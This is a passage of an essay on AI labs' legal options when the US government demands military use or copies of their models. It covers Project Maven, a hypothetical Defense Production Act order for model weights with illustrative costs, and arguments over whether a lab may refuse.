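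A lab can decline military work before it signs a contract, but leaving partway through is harder. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that contracts under the standard defence procurement rules require the supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending. When more than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to abandon Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, Google kept the contract but chose not to seek more work on the project. It won other defence contracts in the following years. Trope also notes that the Pentagon wants rights to modify the AI systems it buys, sometimes without the developer's participation. A lab that grants such rights may lose its best objection to retraining.

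A retaliation claim like Anthropic's is most useful when a lab has openly refused a contract and officials have punished it for what it said. Judge Lin's ruling shows that such a claim can succeed, though the D.C. Circuit rejected it in the case before that court. The claim would help much less against an order to hand over the weights, because a judge could accept that officials disliked the lab and still find that they had a lawful reason to want its model.

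### A secret order for the weights

A hypothetical American lab has $20 billion in annual sales, including $150 million from government contracts. It receives a classified order under the Defense Production Act to hand over a copy of its newest model within ten working days. The costs below are illustrative.

1. **Days 1 to 3.** Only a few cleared employees may read the order. They hire outside lawyers with clearances, at a cost of about $100,000 a day, and check which power the government is citing. They also make sure that nobody deletes the model. Someone who destroys it to obstruct the government could face up to 20 years in prison, far more than for refusing the order.
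2. **Days 4 to 8.** The lab offers alternatives. Officials could use the model on a classified network under a contract, or inspectors could test it at the lab's offices. If the government mainly wants to use the model soon, it may well accept. If it wants to alter the model in private, it will not.
3. **Days 9 and 10.** The lab has to comply, sue or ignore the deadline. Rozenshtein thought that a lab facing an order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, because refusal is a crime. That is sensible advice for unrestricted use, which the government can stop if it loses. It is much riskier for the weights, because no court can be sure of recovering every copy. This lab therefore sues under seal before the deadline.
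4. **Weeks 3 and 4.** A judge temporarily blocks the order, usually for up to 14 days, and hears both sides in private. The lab argues that the Act does not authorise the demand. The government argues that delay endangers national security and may submit evidence the lab's lawyers cannot see, as it did against Yahoo. At the end of week 4, the judge rules for the government and orders the lab to hand over the weights.
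5. **Weeks 5 and 6.** The lab can appeal at once, because federal law allows immediate appeals against injunctions. It does not have to risk contempt first, as it would after an ordinary order to produce evidence. But it must obey in the meantime unless a court suspends the order. If the lab refuses anyway, the fines begin.

If the judge used the Twitter formula, which began at $50,000 a day and doubled daily, the lab would owe $819 million after two weeks. If the lab persuaded the judge to cap the daily fine at $1 million, it would owe about $10.6 million over the same period, or roughly five hours of sales.

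| Choice | Cost by the end of week 6 | Does the government have the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Comply on day 10 | $1 million in legal fees | Yes, permanently |
| Sue, then obey after losing | About $2 million in legal fees | Yes, from the end of week 4 |
| Sue, lose and refuse for two weeks | $3 million in legal fees, plus $10.6 million or $819 million in fines | Not unless officials seize them |

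This lab could easily afford a capped fine, but the possible prosecution of its executives and the loss of its government business would put more pressure on it. It also could not expect the surge of new users that followed Anthropic's public refusal, because customers would not know it had refused.

A lab that sues first and obeys only if it loses ends up little worse off than one that complies immediately, and it has a chance to keep the weights. Even if the lab won, the government could appeal, ask Congress for a clearer power, or look for a copy that a contractor already holds. If it found such a copy, the lab would have to rely mainly on the terms it had agreed with that contractor.

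### Should a lab be able to refuse?

The case for compulsion begins with accountability for defence. Voters can remove a president and Congress can defund a programme, but neither can dismiss a lab's chief executive over a bad judgment about a war. In his post against Anthropic, Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the "COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Amodei accepted much of this in his own statement, agreeing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

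A lab could also refuse the government for worse reasons than Anthropic's. It might dislike the president's party, want a higher price or fear losing customers in a hostile country. If several suppliers imposed their own limits, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which task. A war could also begin before a court or Congress settled the dispute.

Defenders of refusal reply that people cannot always check the decisions of elected officials. In the D.C. Circuit, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supported Amodei's concern about purchased data. In their brief, filed with the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they also argued that existing protections are hard to enforce. A promise to use a model only for lawful purposes offers even less protection if government lawyers interpret the law in secret.

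Capable models may also let a government abuse its power with the cooperation of far fewer people. A government that wanted to watch millions of its citizens once needed thousands of people to read files and follow suspects, and some of them might refuse or talk to the press. If a model can do most of that work, the lab may be one of the last organisations able to object, and it loses most of that ability when it hands over the weights.

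Both arguments become stronger as a model becomes harder to replace. When several companies can supply a similar model, one lab's refusal is like any other business decision, and the government can turn to another supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026. If only one lab had a model that could decide a war, its refusal would be much closer to a veto over national defence. But a government with exclusive control of that model would also be much harder to restrain.

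Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, so that neither the Pentagon nor a company decides alone. Such a law could define when the government may compel access to a model, forbid particular uses, and require a judge's approval before any weights are transferred. The lab could still insist on a hearing, but it would have to obey the result. This would divide responsibility better than leaving the decision to Hegseth or Amodei, though it depends on Congress writing limits that a court can enforce. It would not satisfy a lab that believes a lawful use is wrong, and the lab's employees could only resign, as the Defense Production Act already allows.
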